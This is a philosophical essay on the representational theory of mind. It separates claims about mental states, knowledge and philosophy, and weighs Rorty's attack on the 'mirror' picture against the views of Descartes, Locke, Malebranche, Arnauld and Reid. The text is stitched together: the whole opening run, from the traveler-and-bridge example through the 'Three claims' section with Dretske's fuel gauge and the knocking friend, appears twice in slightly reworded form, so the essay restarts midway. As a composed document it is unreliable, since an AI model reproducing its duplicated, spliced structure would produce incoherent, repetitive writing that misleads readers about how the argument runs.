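# The Representational Theory of Mind and the Critique of Knowledge as Mirroring

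## What it means for a mind to represent the world

According to the representational theory of mind, a person who thinks about a river, or sees one, is in an internal state that stands for the river and can be accurate or inaccurate. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, lists Aristotle, the Scholastics, Descartes and Locke among those who held some form of this theory. Many philosophers since the seventeenth century have also held the stronger view that knowing consists in having accurate internal states of this kind, and that philosophy can judge which ones are accurate. Richard Rorty attacked the stronger view in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). Whether his arguments also damage the representational theory matters to cognitive science and, more recently, to people who study the insides of artificial neural networks.

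A traveler driving to a town across a river believes the bridge is open, but the county closed it that morning. She finds out only when she reaches the barrier. Until then, she keeps driving toward the bridge because what she does depends on what she believes about it.

The traveler's belief is about the bridge. Philosophers call this property of being about something, or standing for it, *intentionality*. The word is only distantly connected with intending to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces it to the Latin *tendere*, and to a picture of the mind as a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. The traveler's intention to cross the river has intentionality, but so do her hope of arriving by noon and her memory of the last trip. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, thought that every mental phenomenon has it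 and no physical phenomenon does.

If intentionality is a relation, it is a strange one. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Brentano suggested that thinking of something might be only "quasi-relational", since the thinker has to exist but the thing thought of need not. The traveler's case is less extreme because the bridge exists, but she could have set out with much the same belief if a flood had carried it off a year ago and nobody had told her.

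The *vehicle* is whatever in the traveler does the representing, presumably a pattern of activity in her brain. The *content* is what that pattern represents, in this case that the bridge is open. The two have different properties. The pattern has a location and lasts for a certain time, but it can't be open or closed to traffic. The same distinction applies to a roadside sign. A painter who replaces its English words with a French translation changes the vehicle but keeps the content. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, the word "vehicle" also lets researchers discuss a brain state without deciding what its content is, or whether it has any.

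A mental state's content determines the condition under which the state is accurate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the general rule that a belief that *a* is *F* is true if and only if *a* is *F*. The traveler's belief is therefore true if and only if the bridge is open. The bridge is closed, so her belief *misrepresents* it, meaning that the belief has a content but the world doesn't match it.

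What a state is about is distinct from how the state represents it. The American philosopher Fred Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, described a person who sees a bush, takes it for an animal crouching beside the path, and runs. Because he sees the bush, his internal state represents the bush, but it represents it *as* a crouching animal. Similarly, a fuel gauge represents the amount of gasoline in the tank, and at a given moment it may represent that amount as almost nothing. Misrepresentation of this kind is an error about a particular thing, which is why the traveler's belief is a mistake about this bridge and not a truth about some other one.

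How a person thinks of an object can matter even when no one is mistaken about its properties. Someone who does not know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for the planet Venus may believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is shining. Both beliefs would be about the same planet, so listing the objects of her beliefs would miss the difference between them.

Any theory of representation must allow for error and for thoughts about things that do not exist. It must also allow representation to run in one direction, since a map can represent a town without the town representing the map. And it must allow a mental state to be about something more distant than its immediate causes. When a traveler reads a notice on her phone about a bridge forty miles away, the belief she forms is about the bridge, not the screen or the light that reached her eyes.

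### The theory and two of its neighbors

The representational theory of mind holds that to believe or desire something is to stand in a certain relation to an internal state that has content. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, to believe that Elvis is dead is to be suitably related to a mental representation with the content that Elvis is dead. Desiring that he be dead, fearing it and regretting it are other relations to the same representation. Similarly, the traveler might believe that the bridge is open while a worried engineer fears that it is, and the two attitudes would have the same content.

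What counts as going wrong depends on whether a person's relation to a representation is belief or desire. If the bridge is closed, the belief that it is open is false, but the desire that it be open is only unsatisfied, because wanting something to be so does not involve taking it to be so.

The theory also treats reasoning as a sequence of such states. The traveler, for example, thinks that if the bridge is open she will arrive by noon, thinks that the bridge is open, and concludes that she will arrive by noon. The theory holds that her belief is about the bridge *because* the internal representation is about the bridge. This leaves open how brain activity comes to be about anything, and philosophers who accept the theory disagree sharply on the answer.

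If internal representations are to explain what people do, their content must also make a difference to behavior. Dretske imagined covering a hole in a wall with a picture of a black horse. A picture of a white cow would have worked just as well, so what the picture depicts does not help explain how it covers the hole.

This commitment goes well beyond the everyday observation that people have beliefs. Daniel Dennett accepts the observation but rejects the commitment. He holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being a creature whose behavior can be successfully predicted by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Paul Churchland, by contrast, argues that beliefs, as common sense conceives them, do not exist, but he still accepts representations of another kind. An argument about belief is therefore not automatically an argument about representation.

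People often conflate the representational theory of mind with the narrower computational theory, on which mental states and processes consist in the occurrence, storage and transformation of information-bearing structures, roughly as in a computer. One well-known version is Jerry Fodor's hypothesis of an inner code with sentence-like structure. Locke could hold a representational theory without any notion of computation, and someone today could reject the computer model and still think that minds contain states with content.

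The other neighboring theory holds that people perceive only inner objects, and infer or guess at the world beyond them. It also uses internal representations, but treats them as the things we are aware of, which the representational theory does not require. Dretske (1983) stated explicitly in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that sensory experience contains representations of daisies, that there are no daisy replicas in the head, and that we perceive the daisies themselves. The fuel gauge is a bad model for the mind in this respect. A driver learns about the tank by looking at a needle, but nobody learns about a bridge by looking at her own neurons, even if she could not see the bridge without them. Worries that representations would cut the mind off from the world usually depend on the assumption that we perceive the representations instead of the world.

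### Three claims

Rorty's quarrel with representation is hard to assess until one separates three claims that its critics and defenders both tend to bundle.

The *claim about states* is that minds contain internal states that represent the world. The *claim about knowledge* is that knowing is having accurate internal representations of what lies outside the mind. The *claim about philosophy* is that, by studying how the mind represents, philosophy can judge which claims to knowledge are sound. The claims about knowledge and philosophy together form what can be called the *mirror picture*, which Rorty set out to destroy.

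A fuel gauge shows why accuracy is not yet knowledge. Dretske gave a strict definition of what it is for a signal to carry information. Let *r* be the signal, say the position of the needle, and let *k* be whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Then *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* just in case

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

A working fuel gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank, because the presence of gas is certain given the reading and was not certain without it. The gauge is reliably accurate, but it knows nothing because it has no beliefs. On this account, the driver knows that there is gas only when the information causes her to believe it.

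A person, unlike a gauge, has a mind, but can also represent something accurately without knowing it. Suppose a friend has arranged to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. Someone hears knocking, pays no attention to the pattern, and believes that the friend has come. The belief is accurate because the friend has come, but any caller's knock would have produced it, so the person does not know who is at the door. Similarly, in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, a person who believes before the draw that her ticket will lose is almost certainly right, but she does not know that it will lose.

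So the claim about states can be true while the claim about knowledge, taken literally, is false. I doubt this alone would have worried many of the philosophers Rorty had in mind, since they could reply that knowledge is accurate representation plus something else.

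## What it means for a mind to represent the world

According to the representational theory of mind, a person who thinks about a river, or sees one, is in an internal state that stands for the river and can be accurate or inaccurate. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, lists Aristotle, the Scholastics, Descartes and Locke among those who held some form of this theory. Many philosophers since the seventeenth century have also believed that knowing consists in having accurate internal states of this kind, and that philosophy can judge which ones are accurate. Richard Rorty attacked this stronger view in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). Whether his arguments also damage the representational theory itself matters to cognitive science and, more recently, to people who study the insides of artificial neural networks.

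A traveler driving to a town across a river believes that the bridge is open, but the county closed it that morning. She keeps driving toward it because her actions depend on what she believes about the bridge, and she discovers her mistake at the barrier.

Her belief is about the bridge. Philosophers call this property of being about something, or standing for it, *intentionality*. The word is only distantly connected with intending to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces it to the Latin *tendere* and a picture of the mind as a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. The traveler's intention to cross the river has intentionality, but so do her hope of arriving by noon and her memory of the last trip. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, thought that every mental phenomenon has it and no physical phenomenon does.

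If intentionality is a relation, it is an unusual one, because its object need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Brentano noticed this and suggested that thinking of something might be only "quasi-relational", since only the thinker has to exist. The traveler's bridge does exist, but if a flood had carried it off a year ago and nobody had told her, she could have set out with much the same belief.

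Something in the traveler, presumably a pattern of activity in her brain, represents the bridge as open. That pattern is the *vehicle*, and what it represents, that the bridge is open, is the *content*. The two have different properties. A neural pattern has a location and a duration, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is open to traffic. Similarly, a painter who replaces the English words on a road sign with French translations changes the vehicle but keeps the content. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the word "vehicle" also lets researchers discuss a brain state without deciding what its content is, or whether it has any.

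A mental state with content has a condition under which it is accurate. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general rule that a belief that *a* is *F* is true if and only if *a* is *F*. The traveler's belief is therefore true if and only if the bridge is open. The bridge is not open, so her belief *misrepresents* it, meaning that the world is not as the belief represents it to be.

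We can distinguish what a state is about from how the state represents it. The American philosopher Fred Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, described a person who sees a bush, takes it for an animal crouching beside the path, and runs. Because he sees the bush, his internal state represents the bush, but it represents the bush *as* a crouching animal. The same distinction applies to a fuel gauge, which represents the amount of gasoline in the tank and may represent that amount as almost nothing. Likewise, the traveler's belief is a mistake about this bridge, not a truth about some other one.

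How a person thinks of a thing can matter even when no one is wrong about its properties. Someone may believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is shining, because she does not know that both names refer to the same planet, Venus. A list of the objects her beliefs are about would not distinguish believing one from believing the other, since both beliefs are about Venus.

Any theory of representation has to allow for error and for thoughts about what does not exist. It must also allow representation to run in only one direction, since a map represents a town but the town does not thereby represent the map. And it has to allow a mental state to be about something other than its nearest causes. The traveler may have formed her belief by reading a notice on her phone, but the belief is about a bridge forty miles away, not about the screen or the light that reached her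 eyes.

### The theory and two of its neighbors

The representational theory of mind is the view that to believe or desire something is to stand in a certain relation to an internal state that has content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives the example of believing that Elvis is dead, which is standing in the right relation to a mental representation with the content that Elvis is dead. Desiring that he be dead, fearing it and regretting it are other relations to the same representation. Similarly, a traveler might believe that a bridge is open while a worried engineer fears it, though their representations have the same content.

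What counts as going wrong depends on whether the mind believes or desires what it represents. If the bridge is closed, the belief that it is open is false, but the desire that it be open is only unsatisfied, because wanting something to be so does not involve taking it to be so.

The theory also treats reasoning as a sequence of representational states. The traveler thinks that if the bridge is open she will arrive by noon, thinks that the bridge is open, and concludes that she will arrive by noon. On this account, her belief is about the bridge because her internal representation is about the bridge. This leaves open how brain activity comes to be about anything, and philosophers who accept the theory disagree sharply on the answer.

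Internal representations can explain what people do only if their content, and not just their presence, makes a difference to behavior. Dretske imagined using a picture of a black horse to cover a hole in a wall. A picture of a white cow would have covered it just as well, so what the picture depicts does not help explain how it covers the hole.

This commitment goes well beyond the everyday observation that people have beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Daniel Dennett among those who reject it. Dennett holds that a creature has beliefs if we can predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. Paul Churchland, by contrast, argues that beliefs, as common sense conceives them, do not exist, but he accepts mental representations of another kind, so an argument against belief is not necessarily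 an argument against representation.

The computational theory of mind is narrower than the representational theory, though people often conflate them and some writers use the two names almost interchangeably. The computational theory holds that mental states and processes consist in the occurrence, storage and transformation of information-bearing structures, roughly as in a computer. One well-known version is Jerry Fodor's hypothesis of an inner code with sentence-like structure. Locke could hold a representational theory without any such notion of computation, and someone today could reject the computer model and still think that minds contain states with content.

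The representational theory also differs from the theory that people perceive only inner objects and infer or guess at the world beyond them. Both theories involve internal representations, but the representational theory does not require that these be the things we are aware of. Dretske (1983) wrote in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that the head contains information about daisies, and in that sense a representation of them, but no daisy replicas, and that what we perceive are the daisies. The fuel gauge is a bad model for the mind in this respect, because a driver learns about the tank by looking at a needle, whereas nobody learns about a bridge by looking at her own neurons, even if she could not see the bridge without them.

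### Three claims

Rorty's quarrel with representation is hard to assess until one separates three claims.

The *claim about states* is that minds contain internal states that represent the world. The *claim about knowledge* is that knowing means having accurate internal representations of what lies outside the mind. The *claim about philosophy* is that philosophy can judge which claims to knowledge are sound by studying how the mind represents. The last two claims together make up the *mirror picture*, which Rorty set out to discredit.

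A fuel gauge shows why accuracy is not yet knowledge. Dretske gave a strict definition of what it is for a signal to carry information. Let *r* be the signal, say the position of the needle, and let *k* be whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Then *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* just in case

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

A working fuel gauge meets this condition. Given its reading, it is certain that there is gas in the tank, which would otherwise be uncertain. The gauge is reliably accurate, but it doesn't know anything because it has no beliefs. On this account, the driver knows that there is gas only when the information causes her to believe it.

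Accurate representation can fall short of knowledge even in a mind, so the point does not depend on the gauge's lacking one. Suppose a friend has arranged to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. Someone hears knocking, pays no attention to the pattern, and correctly believes that the friend has come. That person still does not know who is at the door, because other callers knock too, and any of them would have produced the same belief. Lotteries raise the same problem. In a fair draw with a million tickets and one winner, 999,999 people could correctly believe beforehand that their own ticket will lose, and none of them would know it.

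The claim that minds have states that represent the world can be true even if the claim that knowledge is accurate representation, taken literally, is false. Defenders of the second claim can easily reply that knowledge is accurate representation plus something else, and the real disagreement is over what that something else is. For Dretske, the belief must depend lawfully on the fact. Knowledge is then still a relation between an inner state and the world, as in the mirror picture, but a more demanding one. Rorty thought that the extra ingredient was justification, that justification was a social matter, and that once we understand it we no longer need to think of knowledge as accurate representation. Both positions allow for representations in the traveler's head.

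The claim about philosophy can fail even if knowledge is accurate representation of some kind, because it requires a study of the mind that could judge chemistry or theology without first relying on the knowledge being judged. A driver can check a fuel gauge by putting a rod in the tank, and can find out whether a bridge is open by calling the county. Knowing how an instrument works also helps in deciding when to trust it. A mechanic may know that this make of float sticks, and a psychologist may know in what light people misjudge distances, but the mechanic is relying on settled knowledge about floats and gasoline. Dretske made a related point about measuring instruments. A pointer carries information only if certain conditions are held fixed, such as the elasticity of the spring and the resistance of the leads, and if every logical possibility counted as a real one, nothing would carry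 any information. These examples suggest that the study of how a thing represents depends on other knowledge, as other inquiries do.

### How Rorty's book joins them

Richard Rorty (1931–2007) was an American philosopher who taught at Princeton, the University of Virginia and finally Stanford, where he worked in the comparative literature department. As a pragmatist, he treated vocabularies as tools that are better or worse for particular purposes, not as more or less accurate representations of reality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001), his main target was the idea of knowledge as a mental mirroring of a world outside the mind.

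The opening of *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (pp. 3–4) is the classic statement of how the three claims came to be connected. Rorty describes how philosophers have usually seen their discipline, though he does not endorse their view. On this view, culture is a collection of claims to knowledge made by science, morality, art and religion, and philosophers have the right to judge these claims because they understand the foundations of knowledge. They find those foundations by studying the human being as a knower. The sentence "To know is to represent accurately what is outside the mind" connects this study of minds to philosophy's authority over culture. If so, to understand how knowledge is possible is to understand how the mind constructs its representations. A general theory of representation could then sort the parts of culture into those that represent reality well, those that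 do so less well, and those that only pretend to.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about knowledge. Without that claim, a theory of how minds represent would be a piece of psychology, of no special interest to a physicist or a priest who wanted to know whether he was right. Even with it, the argument has a gap, because a theory of how representations arise need not include a test of which ones are accurate.

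Rorty credits the seventeenth century, and especially Locke, with the idea of a theory of knowledge based on an understanding of "mental processes." He credits the same period, and especially Descartes, with the idea of the mind as a separate entity in which such processes occur. He credits the eighteenth century, and Kant above all, with the notion of philosophy as a tribunal of pure reason that upholds or denies the claims of the rest of culture. In this account, philosophy judges those claims by examining the mind.

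Rorty holds that Kant's view of philosophy as a tribunal presupposed general agreement on Locke's mental processes and Descartes's mental substance. The claim that mental states represent the world, as cognitive scientists now defend it, does not require a separate mental substance, because the states that represent can be patterns of brain activity. How much else the claim inherited from Descartes and Locke depends on what they took an idea to be.

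## Ideas as the mind's objects in Descartes, Locke and their critics

Before the seventeenth century, most European philosophers took their account of perception from Aristotle. He held that an ordinary thing consists of matter organized by a form, and that a person who perceives or understands the thing takes on its form without its matter. He compared the senses to wax, which takes the imprint of a signet ring but none of its gold. Someone who understands what a stone is has in her soul the form that makes it a stone, but not the stone itself. Because he thought the knower and the thing known share a form, Aristotle had little reason to ask whether something in the mind resembles something outside it. He still allowed for mistakes. He thought that people are hardly ever wrong about the colors they see, but that a person who sees something white may be wrong about what the white thing is.

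Galileo, Descartes, Boyle and the other founders of the new mechanical science made this account hard to keep. They explained bodies by the size, shape and motion of small particles, without appealing to forms. On their view, a person sees red because light from a rose's petals sets up motions in her eyes and nerves, not because the rose passes its redness to her. Aristotle had held that color belongs to the world as fully as shape does, so that, as Ott puts it in *Locke on Sense Perception*, seeing a shape just was seeing a colored shape. But if roses have no redness of the kind we see, the redness in a person's experience can't be a form that she received from the rose.

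Philosophers who accepted the new science replaced shared forms with ideas. Matteo Bonifacio (2015) recounts in *Studi Filosofici* that medieval thinkers had used the word "idea" for the patterns God contemplated when he created the world, and that Descartes applied it to the contents of human thought. An idea of the sun is then a state of somebody's mind, while the sun is an enormous hot body, and how the two are related is no longer obvious.

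### Descartes's two ideas of the sun

Descartes's answer starts from a distinction between two kinds of reality. *Formal reality* is the reality a thing has because it exists. The sun has it and the winged horse Pegasus does not. A person's idea of Pegasus also has it while she is thinking of him, because the idea is a real episode of thought. *Objective reality* is the reality a thing has because it represents something. The term misleads modern readers, because for Descartes something exists "objectively" when it exists as an object of thought. The idea of Pegasus therefore has objective reality, though Pegasus does not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Theory of Ideas*, ideas are the only things in Descartes's system that have both kinds of reality.

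Descartes's distinction between ideas considered formally and ideas considered objectively is close to the distinction between vehicle and content, except that his vehicle is a state of an immaterial mind rather than a brain. Considered formally, an idea is a *mode* of the mind, a way in which it thinks, much as a shape is a way in which a body is extended. All of a person's ideas are alike in this respect, but considered objectively they differ as widely as the things they represent.

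In the Third Meditation, Descartes compares two ideas of the sun. One comes from the senses and presents the sun as very small. The other comes from astronomical reasoning and presents it as several times larger than the earth. As modes of his mind, the two ideas are equal, and neither is larger than the other, but they represent the sun as having different sizes. They can't both be accurate, and Descartes concludes that the sensory idea resembles the sun least, even though it seems to come most directly from it.

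Descartes needed a way to tell which ideas to trust. His theory ranks ideas by their objective reality. An idea of an infinite substance has the most, an idea of a finite substance has less, and an idea of a mere mode, such as a shape, has the least. He held that the cause of an idea must have at least as much formal reality as the idea has objective reality, and he used this principle to argue that only God could have caused his idea of God. But the ranking doesn't show which of his two ideas of the sun to trust, because both represent a finite substance and so rank equally.

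The choice depends instead on what Descartes called clarity and distinctness. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, the sensory idea of the sun is confused in the literal sense, because it mixes roundness, which is a feature of bodies, with heat as we feel it, which belongs to the mind. The astronomical idea contains only features that a body can have, such as size, shape and motion. Descartes's rule was that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true, and he argued that a God who is no deceiver guarantees it. The rule lets a thinker test the accuracy of her ideas by examining them, which is an early version of what I have called the claim about philosophy.

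Descartes was less clear about whether an idea is itself something the mind looks at. In the preface to the *Meditations* he wrote that "idea" can mean an operation of the intellect or the thing represented by that operation. He also told a critic, Caterus, that when the mind has an idea of the sun, it is not immediately aware of an actual entity outside the intellect. Many interpreters infer that the immediate object is a mental stand-in for the sun. Others hold that the operation is directed at the sun itself, with no stand-in.

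The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with Socrates standing before a mirror. The image depends on the mirror for its existence and appears on its surface, but it is an image *of* Socrates because it originates in him. The analogy illustrates the two kinds of reality well. It also makes the stand-in reading tempting, because people look at images in mirrors, so it is easy to suppose that something in the mind must be looking at the ideas.

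Paul Hoffman has proposed a reading much nearer to the Aristotelian one. He suggests that the sun itself exists in two ways, formally in the heavens and objectively in the intellect, and that the idea can represent the sun because the same sun exists in both. But Descartes assigns objective reality only to ideas, so Hoffman's reading seems to make the sun an idea.

### Locke's question

John Locke rejected Descartes's innate ideas, but he agreed that we know things only through ideas. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690) he argued that our knowledge is real only so far as our ideas conform to things. He defined an idea as whatever the mind perceives in itself, or whatever is the immediate object of perception, thought or understanding. A snowball produces in us the ideas of white, cold and round, and Locke called its powers to produce them *qualities*.

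Locke then divided qualities in a way that suited the new science. *Primary* qualities are solidity, extension, shape, number, and motion or rest. If someone keeps dividing a grain of wheat until the parts are too small to see, every part will still have some shape, size and solidity. *Secondary* qualities, such as colors, tastes and felt warmth, are only powers that bodies have to produce certain ideas in us through the primary qualities of their tiny parts. Locke held that our ideas of primary qualities resemble something in the body and that our ideas of secondary qualities do not.

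One of Locke's arguments uses a bowl of lukewarm water. A person whose hands start at different temperatures may find the water warm with one hand and cold with the other. The same water cannot be both, so the warmth and the cold as she feels them are not in the water. If warmth is only a motion of particles, the same water can speed up the motion in one hand and slow it down in the other, which explains the result. Locke added that shape is different, since nothing feels like a globe to one hand and a square to the other. He overstated the contrast, because a coin can look round from above and elliptical from the side. The particle explanation is the better part of the argument, and it depends on physics.

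In the fourth chapter of Book 4, Locke raised the obvious objection to his own definition of knowledge as the perception of agreement or disagreement among ideas. By that definition, a man who observes that a harpy is not a centaur seems to know as much as one who observes that a square is not a circle, and a dreamer with many lively ideas may know more than a sober man. Locke accepted that knowledge would be worth little if it stopped at our ideas, and he asked how the mind, "when it perceives nothing but its own ideas", can know that they agree with things themselves.

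Locke's reply varies with the kind of idea. The mind can't make simple ideas such as whiteness or bitterness, so he concluded that things must produce them, in the regular way that God ordained. The idea of whiteness matches the power in a body that produces it, and Locke held that this was all the conformity we need. Complex ideas such as that of a triangle are not supposed to copy anything. A geometer's proof about triangles holds for any real triangle there may be, because a figure that doesn't fit his idea is not what the proof is about. Locke applied the same reasoning to morality. If murder deserves death "in idea", then so does any actual deed that fits the idea.

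Ideas of substances, such as gold or a human being, are different because we intend them as copies, though Locke thought they often fail to be accurate ones. He advised combining only simple ideas that experience has shown to occur together, and he admitted that the resulting knowledge would not reach very far.

The answer about triangles is good, but it does not help with the sun. There, Locke's case depends entirely on his answer about simple ideas, which has two weaknesses. First, a person's inability to produce an idea at will does not show that an external body produced it. Descartes had already considered that some unknown faculty of his own might be producing his sensory ideas, as happens in dreams. Second, Locke secures very little conformity between ideas and things. He allowed that a violet might produce in one man the idea that a marigold produces in another, and he denied that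 either man's idea would then be false, since each could still sort flowers by color. Ott concludes that ideas of secondary qualities are signs of their causes and not representations in Locke's strict sense, which requires resemblance. If that is right, Locke has shown at most that something external regularly accompanies our idea of whiteness.

Locke's contemporaries noticed the problem. Edward Stillingfleet, the bishop of Worcester, coined the phrase "way of ideas" in an attack on Locke in 1697. As Bonifacio reports, Stillingfleet complained that a man who follows this method can conclude that things may be one way or another, but can never determine from his ideas which is true.

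### The veil of perception

Later philosophers turned Stillingfleet's complaint into a general skeptical argument. On their account, ideas hang like a veil between the mind and the world. One can set out the argument as follows:

1. When a person perceives, what she is immediately aware of is an idea in her own mind.
2. Her ideas are distinct from the external things they represent.
3. So she is aware of external things only by way of her ideas.
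4. She can know that an idea is accurate only by comparing it with the thing, or by inferring its accuracy from something else she knows.
5. She cannot make the comparison, because another look at the thing only gives her another idea.
6. She cannot make the inference, because it would require a premise about how ideas are related to things, and she could have established that premise only by comparing them.
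7. So she does not know that any of her ideas is accurate.

A skeptic adds that a person who does not know whether her ideas are accurate knows nothing about the world outside her mind.

Someone who accepts that we are immediately aware only of ideas can still resist the conclusion by denying that inference requires an earlier comparison. Physicists inferred that atoms exist long before anyone could produce an image of one, because atoms explained what they observed. Locke pointed out that the senses confirm one another, as when a man who doubts whether he sees a fire puts his hand in it. An external fire is a natural explanation of why the sight and the pain go together. But in 1710 George Berkeley offered another explanation, that only minds and ideas exist and God produces our ideas in an orderly way. Anyone who infers bodies as the best explanation of her ideas has to say why bodies explain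 this order better than Berkeley's God does.

One can also reject the skeptic's final claim, that we must know our ideas are accurate before we can learn anything from them. Dretske's driver can learn from her fuel gauge that there is gas in the tank without first proving that the gauge is reliable. On a view like his, a person could know that the sun is shining without knowing that her ideas in general are accurate. I think this claim is a real weakness in the argument, though rejecting it will not satisfy someone who wanted to be shown that her ideas are accurate.

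The most radical response is to deny that we are immediately aware of ideas. Two followers of Descartes argued over this point several years before Locke published the *Essay*.

### Malebranche, Arnauld and Reid

Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest, argued in *The Search after Truth* (1674–75) that the mind must be intimately united with whatever it perceives. The soul does not leave the body and travel millions of miles to the sun, so when the mind perceives the sun, something else must be immediately present to it. Malebranche called this an idea. His ideas were real spiritual beings in the mind of God, not states of the perceiver, and he at first called them "representative beings". As Bonifacio explains the theory, a person who looks at the sun has a sensation, which modifies her own soul, and God joins this sensation to a pure idea that she sees in his intellect at the same time.

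Antoine Arnauld, a theologian and a more faithful Cartesian, replied in *On True and False Ideas* (1683) that Malebranche had confused two meanings of "present". One body is present to another when it is near it, but a thing is present to a mind when the mind is thinking of it. The second kind of presence doesn't require the first, so the sun's distance is no reason to introduce a substitute for it. For Arnauld, the idea of the sun is the perception of the sun. We call this one thing a perception in relation to the mind whose state it is, and an idea in relation to the sun, which it is of. He thought this was what Descartes had meant by objective reality, so that saying the sun is "objectively" in my mind means only that I am thinking of it.

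Arnauld's objection seems to me decisive against the argument from distance, but Malebranche had other arguments. He argued that a state of my mind is particular and finite, whereas I can think of circles in general, or of infinity. Two geometers can also think of the same circle, though neither has the other's mental states. He concluded that what they think of can't be a state of either mind. The distinction between vehicle and content suggests a reply. The sentence "there are infinitely many prime numbers" is short, and two people can each write it on a separate sheet of paper. A finite state of a particular mind might likewise have a general content that other minds can share. Arnauld removed the veil of ideas, but he did not explain how a state comes to have any content. He took being about something to be part of the nature of thought.

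A century later, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid rejected the whole tradition as mistaken. He wrote in 1785 that philosophers all take the immediate objects of perception to be "only certain shadows of the external objects". John Yolton's *Perceptual Acquaintance* (1984) made this charge famous again by disputing it. Reid traced the theory of ideas to two assumptions. The first was that the mind can act on, or be acted on by, only what is in immediate contact with it, and the second was that every thought must have an object that exists. If a person thinks of a centaur and there are no centaurs, the second assumption requires some other object, and an inner idea is the obvious candidate. Reid replied that the person is thinking of a centaur, not an idea, because a centaur is an animal and an idea is not.

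Reid also attacked the best-known argument for ideas. David Hume had observed that a table seems to shrink as we walk away from it. The real table does not change, so Hume concluded that we see only an image of it. Reid replied that a table's real size is a length, while its apparent size is the angle it takes up at the eye. A table one meter wide takes up about 28 degrees from two meters away and about 3 degrees from twenty. A real table that we saw directly would therefore have to look smaller from farther away, so Hume's observation is what we should expect if there is no image in between.

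Reid also argued against skeptics who trust reason and introspection but demand proof that perception is reliable. He thought that the same maker had given us all these faculties, and that if one of them could deceive us, so could the others. A skeptic who relies on reason to show that the senses may be wrong is therefore trusting one faculty over another without justification. This argument challenges the idea that our knowledge of our own minds is a secure starting point from which we must justify all other knowledge, though it doesn't prove that perception is accurate.

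None of this counts against the claim that minds have states that represent the world. Reid himself held that perceiving a tree involves a conception of the tree and an immediate conviction that it exists, and a conception of a tree is about a tree. He and Arnauld denied only that such states are what we perceive.

### Whether Rorty's history is right

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, Rorty contrasts Descartes with Aristotle. He describes the Aristotelian intellect as both mirror and eye, because it becomes like what it knows and nothing further has to inspect the result. In the Cartesian model, he argues, an inner eye surveys images in an inner space and tries to work out which are faithful. He charges Locke with confusing an explanation of how we come by our beliefs with a justification of them. Rorty uses this history to suggest that the problem of how the mind reaches the world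 is optional, since we have it only because we inherited a picture that earlier philosophers could have rejected.

Yolton denied that Descartes and Locke had placed ideas between the mind and the world as objects of perception. He argued that from Descartes to Reid the dominant theory of ideas was moving toward direct realism, the view that we perceive external things without perceiving anything in between. On his reading, Locke followed Arnauld and not Malebranche, "idea" meant the cognitive content of a perception, and to exist in the mind was simply to be known or perceived. Yolton's best evidence about Locke comes from Locke's 1693 examination of Malebranche's theory rather than from the *Essay*. Locke objected there that calling ideas spiritual things taught him nothing about them, and said that he took them to be perceptions. Yolton thought that Reid had misread the tradition, and if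 Yolton was right, Rorty repeated the mistake.

Bonifacio finds the reading bold but often unpersuasive. He thinks Yolton, who was sympathetic to direct realism, went looking for it in his authors, and he notes that most of the scholars who took up the label "way of ideas" rejected Yolton's account of what it meant. His objection about Berkeley is strong. Berkeley held that we perceive sensible things directly, but only because he thought they are ideas, so his theory is direct without being realist in the required sense. Hume is also hard to read as a direct realist, since he denied that reason can assure us that bodies exist when we aren't perceiving them.

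The objection about Locke is weaker. Bonifacio points out that, for Locke, ideas of colors resemble nothing in bodies and ideas of substances are always inadequate. But a person can see a clock directly without knowing how it works inside, so the limits of what perception reveals do not show that we perceive something other than the thing itself. Locke's own question is better evidence against Yolton, because a philosopher who thought that ideas were merely acts of perceiving things would have had little reason to worry that the mind perceives only its own ideas. Locke may have treated ideas sometimes as acts of perceiving and sometimes as objects perceived, without settling the matter.

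Gary Hatfield (2001), in *Epistemology and Science in the Image of Modern Philosophy*, argues that the new science was central to Descartes's and Locke's projects, and that Rorty neglected or misunderstood this connection. He also argues that Rorty mistook their examination of our cognitive powers for psychology, when they were asking what those powers entitle us to believe.

Descartes's example of the two suns supports Hatfield. Descartes wanted to know whether to believe his eyes or his astronomy, not to describe his mind for its own sake. The question was urgent for anyone proposing a physics in which the world is very unlike how it looks. Locke, too, explicitly asked for a criterion of agreement between ideas and things, which is a question about justification. He took his distinction between primary and secondary qualities largely from the physics of his day, and he described himself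 as an under-laborer clearing the ground for scientists like Boyle and Newton, rather than as a judge of their work.

Descartes fits Rorty's story better. He told a friend privately that the *Meditations* contained all the foundations of his physics, so he did think that examining the mind could support a science. Rorty also has a point about Locke. Locke answers his own question about simple ideas by saying what causes them, and it is fair to ask how that could show that they are accurate. Hatfield is right that Locke was asking an epistemological question, but it does not follow that his answer was epistemological too.

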